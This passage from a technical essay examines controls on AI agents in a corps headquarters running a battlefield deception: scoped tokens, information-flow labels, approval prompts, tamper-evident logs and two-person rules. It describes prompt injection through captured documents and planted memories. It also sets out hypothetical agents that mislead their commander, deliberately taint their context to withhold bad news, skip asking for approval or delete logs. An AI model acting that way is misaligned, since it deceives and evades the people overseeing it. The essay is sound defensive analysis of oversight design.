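The remedy fails if the request arrives without the requester's credentials. The commander's agent might write in a routine staff report that the enemy's reserve is drifting south and that activity in the north would hold it. The deception agent reads the report, decides that emissions would help and calls the tool for its own task. No agent formally requested the call, so the server has no requester's rights to check. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that capabilities cannot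 prevent every attack of this general kind, where the attacker influences a deputy's choice without handing it a reference. They found restrictions on programs that would prevent these attacks, but the restrictions made the programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. They instead propose tracking where information came from, which policy checks on tool calls can also attempt.

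Strict limits on delegation also block legitimate requests. The commander may have a good reason to want more decoys. His agent could pass the idea to a human planner in the cell, who could then start a new task under the deception officer's authority.

### General tools that can also deceive

A scope identifies an operation but not its purpose. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a scope that lets an agent transfer money but cannot limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can add an amount and a recipient, but each call then needs its own permission. Even then, the permission would not show whether Bob was owed the money.

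The corps has the same difficulty with orders. The commander's agent has the scope orders:draft so that it can help write real orders, and the deception cell's third tool drafts false ones. The drafting is the same, and the orders differ only in who is meant to read them and whether the staff intends to carry them out. The commander's other everyday tools can also be used to mislead, for example to produce a map that omits a minefield or a message telling a battalion that a damaged bridge is open.

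The corps can list every deception tool if it classifies them by approved purpose. The list would contain only the deception cell's three tools, and an auditor could check it against the approvals. Shared equipment, such as a transmitter, can send both real and false traffic, so the corps could give each use its own tool and scope.

A list of tools denied to the commander's agent because of their capabilities would have to include every tool that writes, draws or sends, and would soon be out of date. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public Model Context Protocol repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A headquarters would have far fewer, but if it denied the agent every tool that could mislead someone, the agent could not draw the commander a map or send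 his messages.

Scoping credentials by recipient avoids some of this difficulty because nobody has to decide whether a tool is deceptive. The corps could let the deception agent send only to the decoy emitters and to channels the enemy watches. That agent could then not send false orders directly to a friendly headquarters, which would help enforce the Army's ban on misleading its own government. The commander's agent could send only to the commander, his staff and subordinate units. It could still draft a misleading order, but could not plant it with the enemy.

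Recipient limits work best for addressed messages, because false radio traffic reaches anyone with a suitable receiver, including the corps's own signals staff. The limits also don't stop falsehoods sent to permitted recipients, and the commander's agent must be able to reach the commander. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent leaks to a recipient that is both authorized and visible to outsiders. Their proof concerns secrets, but a monitor that ignores content also cannot distinguish a true briefing from a false one.

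The purpose field in their prototype does not solve this, because the monitor checks only that the purpose label on a call falls within the label on the grant. A call labeled "brief the commander" would pass regardless of what the briefing contained. The corps could require the agent to explain its intent in more detail, but the model would also write that explanation, so the explanation's honesty would depend on the model's disposition.

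### Testing the tokens on the corps's four cases

Scoped tokens prevent the commander's agent from reading the deception appendix if the appendix stays on the deception cell's server, because the agent has no token for that server. They do not help once a planner has saved the appendix in a shared folder that the agent is allowed to search. Limiting who the deception agent can send messages to would stop it from sending the plan to the staff by mistake.

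Tokens are most useful against unauthorized use. They block direct calls from the commander's agent, and the rule on delegated rights blocks its formal requests through the deception agent. The deception agent could still schedule emissions that no commander has approved, because decoys:schedule covers any decoy at any hour. The corps could limit each token to a single numbered event in the deception plan. A token for event 14, for example, might permit emissions only at the northern site from 0200 to 0400. Separate permissions for each event are less of a burden when the approved plan already lists the events, but they would work poorly for improvised radio traffic.

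If the commander with authority over the deception ends it at 0230, the server must stop the emissions then, even if the token has not expired. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a change in permissions has to interrupt agents mid-task, and that agents can keep running after someone shuts down the agent supervising them.

The agent's permissions let it read the inherited false entry, because the imaginary division is listed among the available forces it looks up under units:read. A separate identity helps if the deception agent created the entry, because the system can then trace the entry to that agent. In the corps's case, the entry carries only the name of the signals staff who logged it.

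The agent also needs no permission beyond units:read to make the false report, and if it does so in a chat window, the server has no token to check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explicitly does not address how to eliminate deceptive behavior within models. An investigator could use the agent's separate identity to tell which agent wrote the report, but not why it was false.

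## Policy checks on tool calls

A scoped token identifies the agent making a call but not what prompted the call, such as a suggestion in a staff report. A policy engine, which is a reference monitor for tool calls, can allow or refuse a call based partly on what the agent has read.

### Allow and deny rules

The simplest policy engine uses a fixed list. The corps might let the commander's agent search records and draw maps but deny it the radio tool. This works well when each tool does one narrow job.

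Policy checks work badly for a command line, where a single tool can do almost anything and the policy engine has to judge the text of each command. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives two examples. In March 2026, a bug made Claude Code check only the first command in a chain against the deny list, so a forbidden command could still run if it followed a harmless one. An agent that is forbidden to open a file directly may also be able to run a short program that opens it.

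Someone also has to write the list of permissions in advance. A phone app has one purpose, so its developer can say what permissions it needs, but an agent's task changes with every request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes reliably translating ordinary-language requests into exact policies as an open research problem.

A fixed list also allows or blocks the same calls regardless of what the agent has read. A message to the general staff is harmless before the agent opens the deception appendix, but could leak the decoy plan afterward. The corps can't block all of the agent's messages, so it needs a rule that depends on what the agent has read.

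### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels every item an agent reads and carries the label forward to whatever the agent produces. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that does this. Each label has two parts. The integrity part is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), depending on whether an outsider could have tampered with the source. The confidentiality part can be a list of the people who may read the item.

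The agent's context, meaning all the text the model is working from, also has a label. When the agent reads a new item, the engine combines the item's label with the context's. The combined label is untrusted if either one is, and it lists only the readers who appear on both. Anything the model then writes gets the context's label, because nobody can reliably tell which inputs shaped a particular sentence.

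Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the condition for a call to tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ. The call may go ahead only if

ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

- ℓ is the label of the context in which the model decided to make the call.
- ℓᵢ is the label of the argument aᵢ.
- π_f is the most restrictive context label that the tool's policy accepts.
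- πᵢ is the most restrictive label that the policy accepts for argument aᵢ.
- ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than". T ⊑ U is true and U ⊑ T is false. For reader lists, ℓ ⊑ π is true if everyone on π's list is also on ℓ's list.

Integrity levels here put untrusted material at the top, the reverse of Biba's ordering, so that one symbol can serve for both secrecy and integrity.

Kolluri and colleagues use two main policies. "Trusted action" requires the context and any argument that matters to be trusted. "Permitted flow" requires every recipient of a message to be on the reader list of the data it contains.

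Suppose a planner has saved the deception appendix in a shared folder. The folder's permissions let the commander's agent open the file, but the file still has its own label.

1. The agent has read only ordinary staff records. Its context label is (T, {commander, deception officer, general staff}).
2. The agent opens the appendix, which has the label (T, {commander, deception officer}). Both labels are trusted, so the context stays trusted. The general staff are not on both lists, so the context label becomes (T, {commander, deception officer}).
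3. The model requests a message to the general staff about bridging units in the north. The text of the message takes the context's label.
4. The permitted-flow policy accepts text of any integrity if the general staff may read it, so π_text = (U, {general staff}). The general staff are not on the text's reader list. ℓ_text ⊑ π_text is therefore false, and the engine refuses the call.

The engine would allow a message to the commander alone. It would block the message to the staff however the model worded it, even if the wording could get past a cross-domain guard's word filter.

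To protect a compartment from its own side's agent, however, the corps would have to change one default and require permitted flow for every message. Kolluri and colleagues let a tool that sends data satisfy either policy. The appendix comes from authorized planners, so the context in step 3 is still trusted, and the message would pass as a trusted action. This default makes sense as a defense against outside attackers, because the designers assume that the user wanted the message sent if no attacker could have influenced the context.

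The integrity part of the label guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in an email, file or web page so that a model treats it as an instruction. For example, a captured enemy document might contain a request to put the northern radio network on the air. Reading the document makes the agent's context untrusted (U). The radio tool requires a trusted context (T), and U ⊑ T is false, so the engine refuses the call. The engine needs only the source of the text to make this decision, whereas a cross-domain guard would have to recognize the instruction.

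The cell could protect its deception agent in the same way by labeling text from agents outside the cell as untrusted. The deception agent could then read the suggestion about the enemy's reserve but could not schedule decoys after reading it.

### Why labels only tighten

After reading that report, the deception agent could not schedule the decoys in its approved plan either. Combining labels can remove readers or lower trust but can never restore them. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that with N possible readers and k levels of trust, a label can tighten at most N + k − 1 times. For forty officers and two levels, that is at most 41 times, after which nobody may read what the agent writes. Access can also shrink much faster, since one page restricted to two people immediately cuts a list of forty readers to two.

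Researchers call this problem label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulation without a language model. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, divided each task among a team of agents and counted the calls that carried a sensitive label. When four of the 20 calls introduced sensitive data, the share of calls labeled sensitive was about five percentage points higher in a five-agent team that relayed everything through a coordinator than in an ideal team with direct links. A team in which every agent could contact every other matched the ideal, but had more links to monitor.

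A command-facing agent that collects reports from every staff section is in much the same position as the coordinator, so it would pick up every section's labels. Gregory and colleagues also found that no arrangement eliminated the problem, but concentrating the sensitive tools on particular agents reduced it, which supports giving the deception cell its own agent.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced a call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) tested this on an agent built on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. The method removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9 percent of episodes. None of 34 attack calls got past an integrity policy. The corps might accept that miss rate for routine records, but a dropped label on the deception plan could expose the whole operation.

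### Separating the planner from the reader

An agent can avoid label creep if the model that makes decisions never sees the restricted text. In the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and calls tools but doesn't read untrusted material. That material goes to a second, quarantined model that has no tools.

CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on this pattern. The planner turns the user's request into a program before any outside data arrives, and the reader extracts values for the program to use. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy based on those records.

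FIDES lets the planner react to what the agent finds. If a search result would tighten the context's label, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or ask the reader a question whose answer must take a fixed form, such as whether a captured document mentions a bridge. It can also open the variable and accept the tighter label.

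Restricting answers to a fixed format limits what an attacker can smuggle through, but Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a compromised reader can still choose a false value from the permitted ones. The answer should therefore stay untrusted unless someone deliberately decides to trust it.

Tracking labels correctly is also difficult. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe how CaMeL can leak information when a program skips a step. Suppose a program changes a public variable only if a secret balance is below some threshold. If the balance is higher, the variable stays the same and keeps its public label, but its value now reveals something about the balance. They built an alternative called LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Their computer-checked proof shows that secret inputs cannot influence public outputs, and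 untrusted inputs cannot influence trusted outputs, except through explicit exemptions or by affecting whether a program finishes.

Later systems are designed to recover some of the usefulness lost to labels. Prudentia, by Kolluri and colleagues, extends FIDES by telling the planner which labels and policies apply, so that it can look for a permitted way to do the task. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterward.

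In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker traces the labels through every step and rejects the whole plan if any step would break a policy. SPA also saves results with their labels for later tasks and shows the planner only a description of each result. A note from the deception cell's morning work would therefore keep its restrictions in the afternoon. Saved notes can also carry attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a malicious document or website could plant instructions in the memory of a ChatGPT app, causing the app to send the user's later conversations to an attacker.

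A plan written in advance suits a question such as which bridges can carry tanks, but it works much less well for an open-ended investigation, where each finding determines where to look next. APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, instead lets the agent create a temporary copy of itself. The copy reads the restricted material, returns a short answer in a fixed format and disappears with its context, and the original agent can keep its label if the policy allows. APPA also works out the label that a call would produce before running it, because checking only the label from before the call would miss the leak when a tool reads a confidential file and emails it in one step.

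ELBA, a system by Zhou and colleagues, uses a programming language as its policy engine. The agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, where a program's type shows what effects it can have. A type checker rejects programs that would have a forbidden effect, and further checks apply while a program runs.

### What the evaluations found

Most of these systems use AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. Attackers' instructions appear in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads.

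| System | Test | Successful attacks | Effect on tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | AgentDojo | None with suitable policies | 6.3 percent fewer than a basic agent with policy checks off; 8 percent more with them on, using GPT-4o |
| Prudentia (Kolluri and colleagues) | AgentDojo for tasks; 84 cases on imitation GitLab and Reddit sites for attacks | None, against 15–61% for an unprotected agent | 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, against 50.1% for FIDES, using o3-mini |
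| SPA (Girrens and Wang) | AgentDojo, 949 attacked runs | 0.0%, against 0.4% without label checks | Fell from 53.0% to 29.0% |
| APPA (Kravchenko and colleagues) | 1,320 runs on two sets of workplace tasks | None | 88–90% on corporate tasks, against 90–92.5% for unguarded agents; 64–77% on the other set |
| ELBA (Zhou and colleagues) | 735 runs per model on messaging tasks, with compromised subagents | None, against 16–42% without policies | Fell from 67–76% to 40–48% |
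| LLMbda (Garby and colleagues) | AgentDojo banking tasks, 1,296 attacked runs | 2 | Similar to CaMeL without policy checks, which halve CaMeL's result |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different models, tasks and policies. SPA's loss is the most worrying for a headquarters. With label checks on, the checker rejected about 53 percent of the plans, typically because they used untrusted data in a call that required trusted data. Military staff often do the same, for example when they turn a report of enemy movement from an uncertain source into an order to a battalion.

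APPA's loss on corporate tasks is much smaller, but its tests cover only 44 task designs, repeated many times. In tests by Kravchenko and colleagues, a version without temporary copies completed 56.5 percent of corporate tasks, and a version without suggestions for resolving a refusal completed 35 percent. These recovery methods therefore accounted for much of APPA's usefulness, but the blocking did not depend on them, since no attacks succeeded in either version.

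Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison makes label checks look worse than they are, because an unprotected agent in a sensitive job normally has to ask a person before each consequential call. In their AgentDojo tests with o3-mini, a basic agent completed only 24.3 percent of tasks without asking, and adding labels alone raised this to 35.5 percent.

Without any policy, all four models in the ELBA test had resisted all 105 standard attacks on AgentDojo's messaging tasks, so those attacks could not show whether the policies worked. Zhou and colleagues therefore used an unusually strong attack, giving the attacker's text directly to the subagents as their task. This comes closest to testing the checks against a hostile model, although the attacker's instructions still came from outside the model.

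None of the evaluations in the table tests an agent that deceives its own user unprompted. Kolluri and colleagues treat the planning model as trusted and set aside its hallucinations and misunderstandings. Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures that arise independently of information flow. Kravchenko and colleagues, however, intend their guarantees to hold no matter what the model requests. A deceptive agent behind APPA should therefore be no more able to use a forbidden radio tool than an honest one. This action limit covers the agent's tool use, not whether its statements are true.

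Agents can also leak without any injected instruction. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), Shim, Karim and colleagues got agents to reveal private information through requests that looked like ordinary shared work. Defenses that relied on the model to identify privacy decisions often failed because it missed them. A check outside the model's context reduced leakage to between 0 and 3.3 percent. With this check, the agent completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the best of the other defenses. This study also assumes that the agent would not leak on purpose.

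### The report as a tool call

In FIDES, an agent finishes a task by replying to the user. The reply is not a tool call, so an engine that checks only tool calls will miss it. Kravchenko and colleagues tested a version of FIDES whose policy did not check what passed from the agent's memory to the user. When the agent's prompt encouraged it to follow embedded instructions, 103 of 150 attacks through planted memories succeeded.

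The corps can close this gap by making "report to the commander" a tool with its own policy and removing every other route to his screen. Several systems already do something similar. SPA treats the user's display as a destination with its own policy and puts a redaction mark in place of any item that violates it. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a program fails when it tries to write to the user after reading an outside web page.

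Suppose the report tool accepts only trusted text that the commander may read, so π_text = (T, {commander}). The deception cell has planted a false order for the enemy, and a copy comes back to the corps in captured enemy traffic. The staff label all such traffic untrusted (U). Once the agent has read the order, its context is untrusted, and so is the sentence it writes about a division in the north. U ⊑ T is false, so the engine withholds the sentence. This check requires no information about the deception, so the corps can protect its commander without revealing the plan to more people.

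The same policy would withhold every genuine intercept, and a commander needs those. The corps could let untrusted text through with a visible warning that it is unconfirmed. But once the agent read one intercept, the warning would appear on everything it wrote afterwards, including its summary of the engineer reports, and the commander would soon ignore the warning. Variables could prevent this by letting the planner place the intercept in the briefing without reading it, so that the warning applies only to the paragraph containing it.

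The false report passes this policy without a warning, just as it satisfied the older access rules. Both engineer reports are trusted and open to the staff, so the statement that the crossing is on schedule takes the label (T, {commander, general staff}). That label satisfies π_text = (T, {commander}), so the engine delivers the statement.

In SPA, the planner can write a sentence into its plan before any tool has run. The sentence takes the label of the commander's question, so it counts as trusted even though the planner has seen neither engineer report. This is reasonable for SPA's purpose, because no attacker has had a chance to influence the planner. But a trusted label means only that no untrusted source has affected the text, so the sentence could still be false if the model made it up.

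Type checking can prevent an agent from inventing some kinds of information. Zhou and colleagues built an agent that compiles bibliographies and required every entry to come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Only the function that fetches an entry from DBLP can create a value of the required type, so a program that tries to add an invented entry fails the type check. The corps could similarly require the arrival time in a briefing to come from the engineers' records. Briefings that never leave the headquarters would then have the same kind of sourced fields that a cross-domain guard uses.

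The type guarantees where an entry came from, but the agent could still choose an outdated entry or leave out bad news, as it could with sourced fields. The model could also write anything in the text around the checked values.

### The test cases under a policy engine

A policy engine gives the corps a second chance to stop a leak if the access limits fail, provided the appendix still has its label. But once the agent has opened the appendix, it can't message the staff about anything until someone restarts it with a clean context.

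Labels alone don't prevent unauthorized use. The commander's request for help in holding the enemy's reserve comes from a trusted source, so a call to the radio tool would pass the trusted-action policy if the tool were on the agent's list. APPA also keeps a log of what tools have done, and a policy can require that a particular event is, or is not, already in the log. The corps could use such a rule to allow event 14 of the deception plan only if the log contains its approval and no earlier transmission of it. The log depends on what tools report, so if a tool transmits but fails to confirm it, the engine might allow a second transmission.

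Whether a policy check catches the inherited falsehood depends on how the corps labels its signals log. Costa and colleagues give a company database as an example of a trusted source and the public web as an example of an untrusted one. By that standard, the corps's own log is trusted, so the report of the imaginary division would reach the commander without a warning. To prevent this, the staff would have to label each entry by the origin of the signal, an unidentified transmitter, rather than by who wrote it down.

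The engine passes the false report, and it can also block a true one. If the agent opens an unconfirmed intercept before it summarizes the engineer reports, the engine will treat the agent's warning that the bridging equipment is late as untrusted, and a strict policy will withhold it. An agent could cause this by accident, or deliberately to hide the delay from the commander.

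## Logs and human approval of tool calls

A policy engine applies rules written in advance, but some tool calls need judgment that nobody has put into a rule. The corps can hold those calls until a person approves or refuses them. If the deception agent tries to switch on the wrong emitters, the approver can stop it. A log records the call without holding it, so it only helps somebody find out afterward what happened.

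Human approval limits what an agent can do as long as software outside the model holds the tool call until a person approves it. Telling the agent to ask first is not enough, because it might make the call without asking.

### What a log should record

Suppose the deception agent calls the decoy tool for event 14 of the deception plan. A useful record might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
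|---|---|
| Identity | Deception agent, its model version, and the deception officer it acts for |
| Operation and arguments | Switch on emitters, northern site, 0200 to 0400 |
| Data read | The event schedule and two staff reports, in the versions the agent read |
| Policy result | Allowed by the token for event 14; sent for approval |
| Approver | The officer's name, the decision and the time |
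| Outcome | Emitters on at 0200 and off at 0400, confirmed by a separate receiver |

Some misuse can't be detected without the list of data read, even though that list takes the most storage. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that records an agent's calls and traces each file back to the files it came from. They tested it on 80 actions that broke a user's instructions only because of earlier steps. The full monitor caught 69 of them, compared with 48 without the links between files and 16 without the running record of earlier steps.

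Their monitor never relies on the agent's own account of what it did. The corps shouldn't either, because an agent that keeps its own log could omit or misdescribe a call. The surrounding software should send each entry to a separate server where the agent cannot change or delete it. Even an agent that isn't hostile might delete a log to free disk space. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists disabling logging among the actions the company's automated checker blocks by default.

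*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20 percent said they logged or audited what the agents did.

### What an approver sees

Many approval prompts give a person little information for judging the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask only whether to allow the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

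The person approving a request can't rely on the agent's own explanation of it, because the agent might describe a transmission to the enemy as an equipment test. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing between job applicants, with the help of an agent that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6 percent noticed that it was misleading them. Security warnings often made people trust the agent more. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the work and make checking easy.

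The software should copy the operation, time, site and recipient directly from the tool call into the approval prompt. If the agent changes any of them after the approval, the software should ask for approval again.

Even the exact call may not show an approver that a request breaks the user's instructions. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor, an approved recipient, a file that contains the raw invoices. Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

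| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving people more information produced most of the improvement. The gain from rearranging it is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

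### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Most of the data on how people treat these prompts in daily work comes from coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

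Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so an officer guarding a real operation may do better. But the survey by Wu and colleagues gives little reason to expect that high stakes make people careful. In it, 64 percent of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, and those working on safety-critical systems reported doing this more often than others for six of the seven types. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

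Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, can affect even a fresh and attentive reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones.

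Training does not remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received sound recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, while those who received planted errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3 percent. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better with none.

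The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A prompt that takes one click to approve but requires a written reason to refuse would therefore push reviewers toward approval.

Some military evidence suggests the opposite. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. The study found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike might cause high collateral damage. According to a co-author's account for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers. Defense One (2026) reports that West Point cadets were less than half as likely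 as the general public to trust a mistaken AI.

These results are a good reason not to assume that officers will approve whatever a machine proposes, but wary officers may also refuse sound requests. An officer reviewing a request to switch on an emitter in an empty field may behave more like the programmers, because the request lacks the obvious reason to hesitate that comes with a decision to kill.

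### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose the corps's agents make 200 requests a day that need approval, and 1 percent of them are wrong. That makes two wrong requests a day. The number that gets through depends on the share that the reviewer catches:

2 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.4 a day

2 × (1 − 0.50) = 1 a day

Over a 30-day operation, the better reviewer approves 12 wrong requests and the other approves 30. A reviewer who caught only 13.6 percent, like Anthropic's testers, would approve about 52. One badly timed transmission could expose the deception.

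Careful review also takes time, almost two hours for 200 requests at 33 seconds each. If the corps's reviewers refused legitimate requests as often as the volunteers with the best prompt did, they would turn down about 28 of the 198 good ones. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so they knew or soon found out that bad requests were common. A reviewer who sees 99 proper requests for every wrong one can more easily start approving everything.

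Asking for approval less often would help. The agent that Kolluri and colleagues built needs human approval only when its policy engine cannot show that a call complies with policy, which cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 on the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent can also ask the user to endorse a source once, such as an email listing ten tasks, instead of approving ten calls. The user still has to read the email carefully, because one careless endorsement would cover all ten calls.

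An automated checker can take over some of the work. Anthropic's checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, it missed 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. It could likewise treat the commander's request for help in holding the enemy's reserve as consent. Anthropic does not consider the checker a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

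*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends capping each reviewer's workload and planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewer catches. Five planted requests a day would give the corps 100 in 20 days. If the reviewer caught 80 of them, the reviewer's true catch rate would probably be within about eight points of 80 percent. The decoy tool would have to discard a planted request even if the reviewer approved it.

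### Need to know and the shortage of reviewers

An approver can't judge event 14 without knowing the deception plan. An officer who is not on the access roster would either take a request to switch on emitters at an empty site for a mistake or work out the secret from it. The approvers must therefore come from the roster, which is mostly the deception cell, whose members wrote the plan and want it to succeed.

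An auditor needs the same clearance, because the log describes each event and identifies the documents behind it. If the corps copied the cell's log to the security team that monitors the rest of its network, the copy would be a leak. Without a copy, that team might still notice unexplained transmissions. But it will probably have instructions to ignore the cell's equipment, so it would ignore unapproved transmissions too.

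Secrecy also makes fatigue worse, because every reviewer added to catch mistakes is another person who could reveal the plan. If the corps capped each reviewer at 50 requests a day, 200 daily requests would take four cleared reviewers, or eight if two people had to approve each call.

The corps could ask the headquarters that approved the deception for a cleared inspector from outside the cell. People at that headquarters already know about the deception, so using one of them would add little to the risk of exposure. The inspector could compare the log with the approved schedule and check whether any false order went to a friendly headquarters. However, he may be slow to question a plan his own superiors approved, and monthly inspections can't stop a tool call before it runs.

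A sealed log would let outsiders hold evidence that they cannot read:

1. Software encrypts each log entry with a key that only cleared people can use.
2. It computes a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data behind it. Each hash covers the encrypted entry c and the previous hash: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, cᵢ).
3. Every hour, it sends the latest hash to an office outside the corps. A fixed schedule prevents the office from learning when the cell is busy.
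4. If somebody later alleges misuse, a cleared inspector decrypts the log and recomputes the hashes. If anyone has changed or removed an entry that the office's hashes cover, they will no longer match.

This protects the evidence from the cell's own members, but nobody reads it until somebody has a reason to ask. The corps could add a check that runs without revealing the plan. Software on the cell's network would check each transmission for a matching approval number and show an uncleared auditor only how many had none. Any number above zero would justify calling the inspector. The check would not catch an improper transmission that a tired officer had approved.

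### The test cases with logs and approval

Suppose the commander's agent has opened the misfiled deception appendix and asks to send a summary to forty officers. An approver who sees only the recipients will find nothing wrong. A prompt that also lists the sources would alert him, but it would also reveal the plan to him if he is not cleared for it. The software could send such requests to a cleared approver instead, as long as the appendix still has its label. If the summary has already gone out, the log at least lists the officers who received it.

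Human approval works best against unauthorized use. The radio tool can hold every call until a cleared officer has compared it with the event schedule, and there should be few enough calls for him to read each one properly. The corps commander should not be the only approver, because he cannot give final approval to the deception.

An approver would find almost nothing to refuse in the case of the inherited falsehood, because reading the signals log and writing a briefing are both routine for the agent. The log of the agent's calls shows that the imaginary division came from an entry by the signals staff, but an investigator without clearance would conclude that the agent had correctly reported a good source.

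An approver would need to see the two engineer reports beside the agent's sentence to catch the false report. A log of tool calls may not contain the sentence if the agent delivers it in a chat window, so the corps should record everything the agent tells the commander.

With that record, an investigator could establish that the agent had received both reports when it wrote that the crossing was on schedule. That would rule out the possibility that it was only repeating a falsehood it had been given, but the agent might have misread the reports or misled the commander on purpose. The agent's written reasoning, if logged, would be a further clue, although the same model wrote it. The commander may already have ordered the crossing by the time the investigator reads the log.

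## Two-person rules

A tired or dishonest officer who approves the wrong transmission can expose the whole deception, so the corps might require a second officer to approve transmissions too. Under a two-person rule, an action takes effect only if two authorized people approve it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue that assessors use when a system needs an authority to operate, calls this dual authorization and lets each organization choose which commands need it.

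Under a two-person rule, both people have an equal power to refuse. People often confuse the rule with separation of duties. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, notes that the finance and computer industries also use that name for two-person control. But separation of duties assigns different steps to different people, and none of them has to check another's work. A chain of approval, such as the one that takes a deception plan two echelons up, also differs from a two-person rule because a superior can overrule the people below him.

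### Nuclear weapons and cryptographic keys

The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) applies a two-person rule to anyone who handles nuclear weapons. Units mark no-lone zones, where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Each person must hold a reliability certificate, have completed safety training, know the requirements of the task and be able to detect a wrong step promptly. Two people with only interim certificates may not form a pair. The unit must report a violation if someone is alone in the zone with an opportunity to tamper, even if that person touches nothing.

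The rule covers the handling of weapons, not the decision to use them, which a Department of Defense instruction reserves for the President alone. In missile silos, a launch takes two keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. A second approval for the corps's radio tool would likewise check only that a transmission is the approved one, not whether the deception is a good idea.

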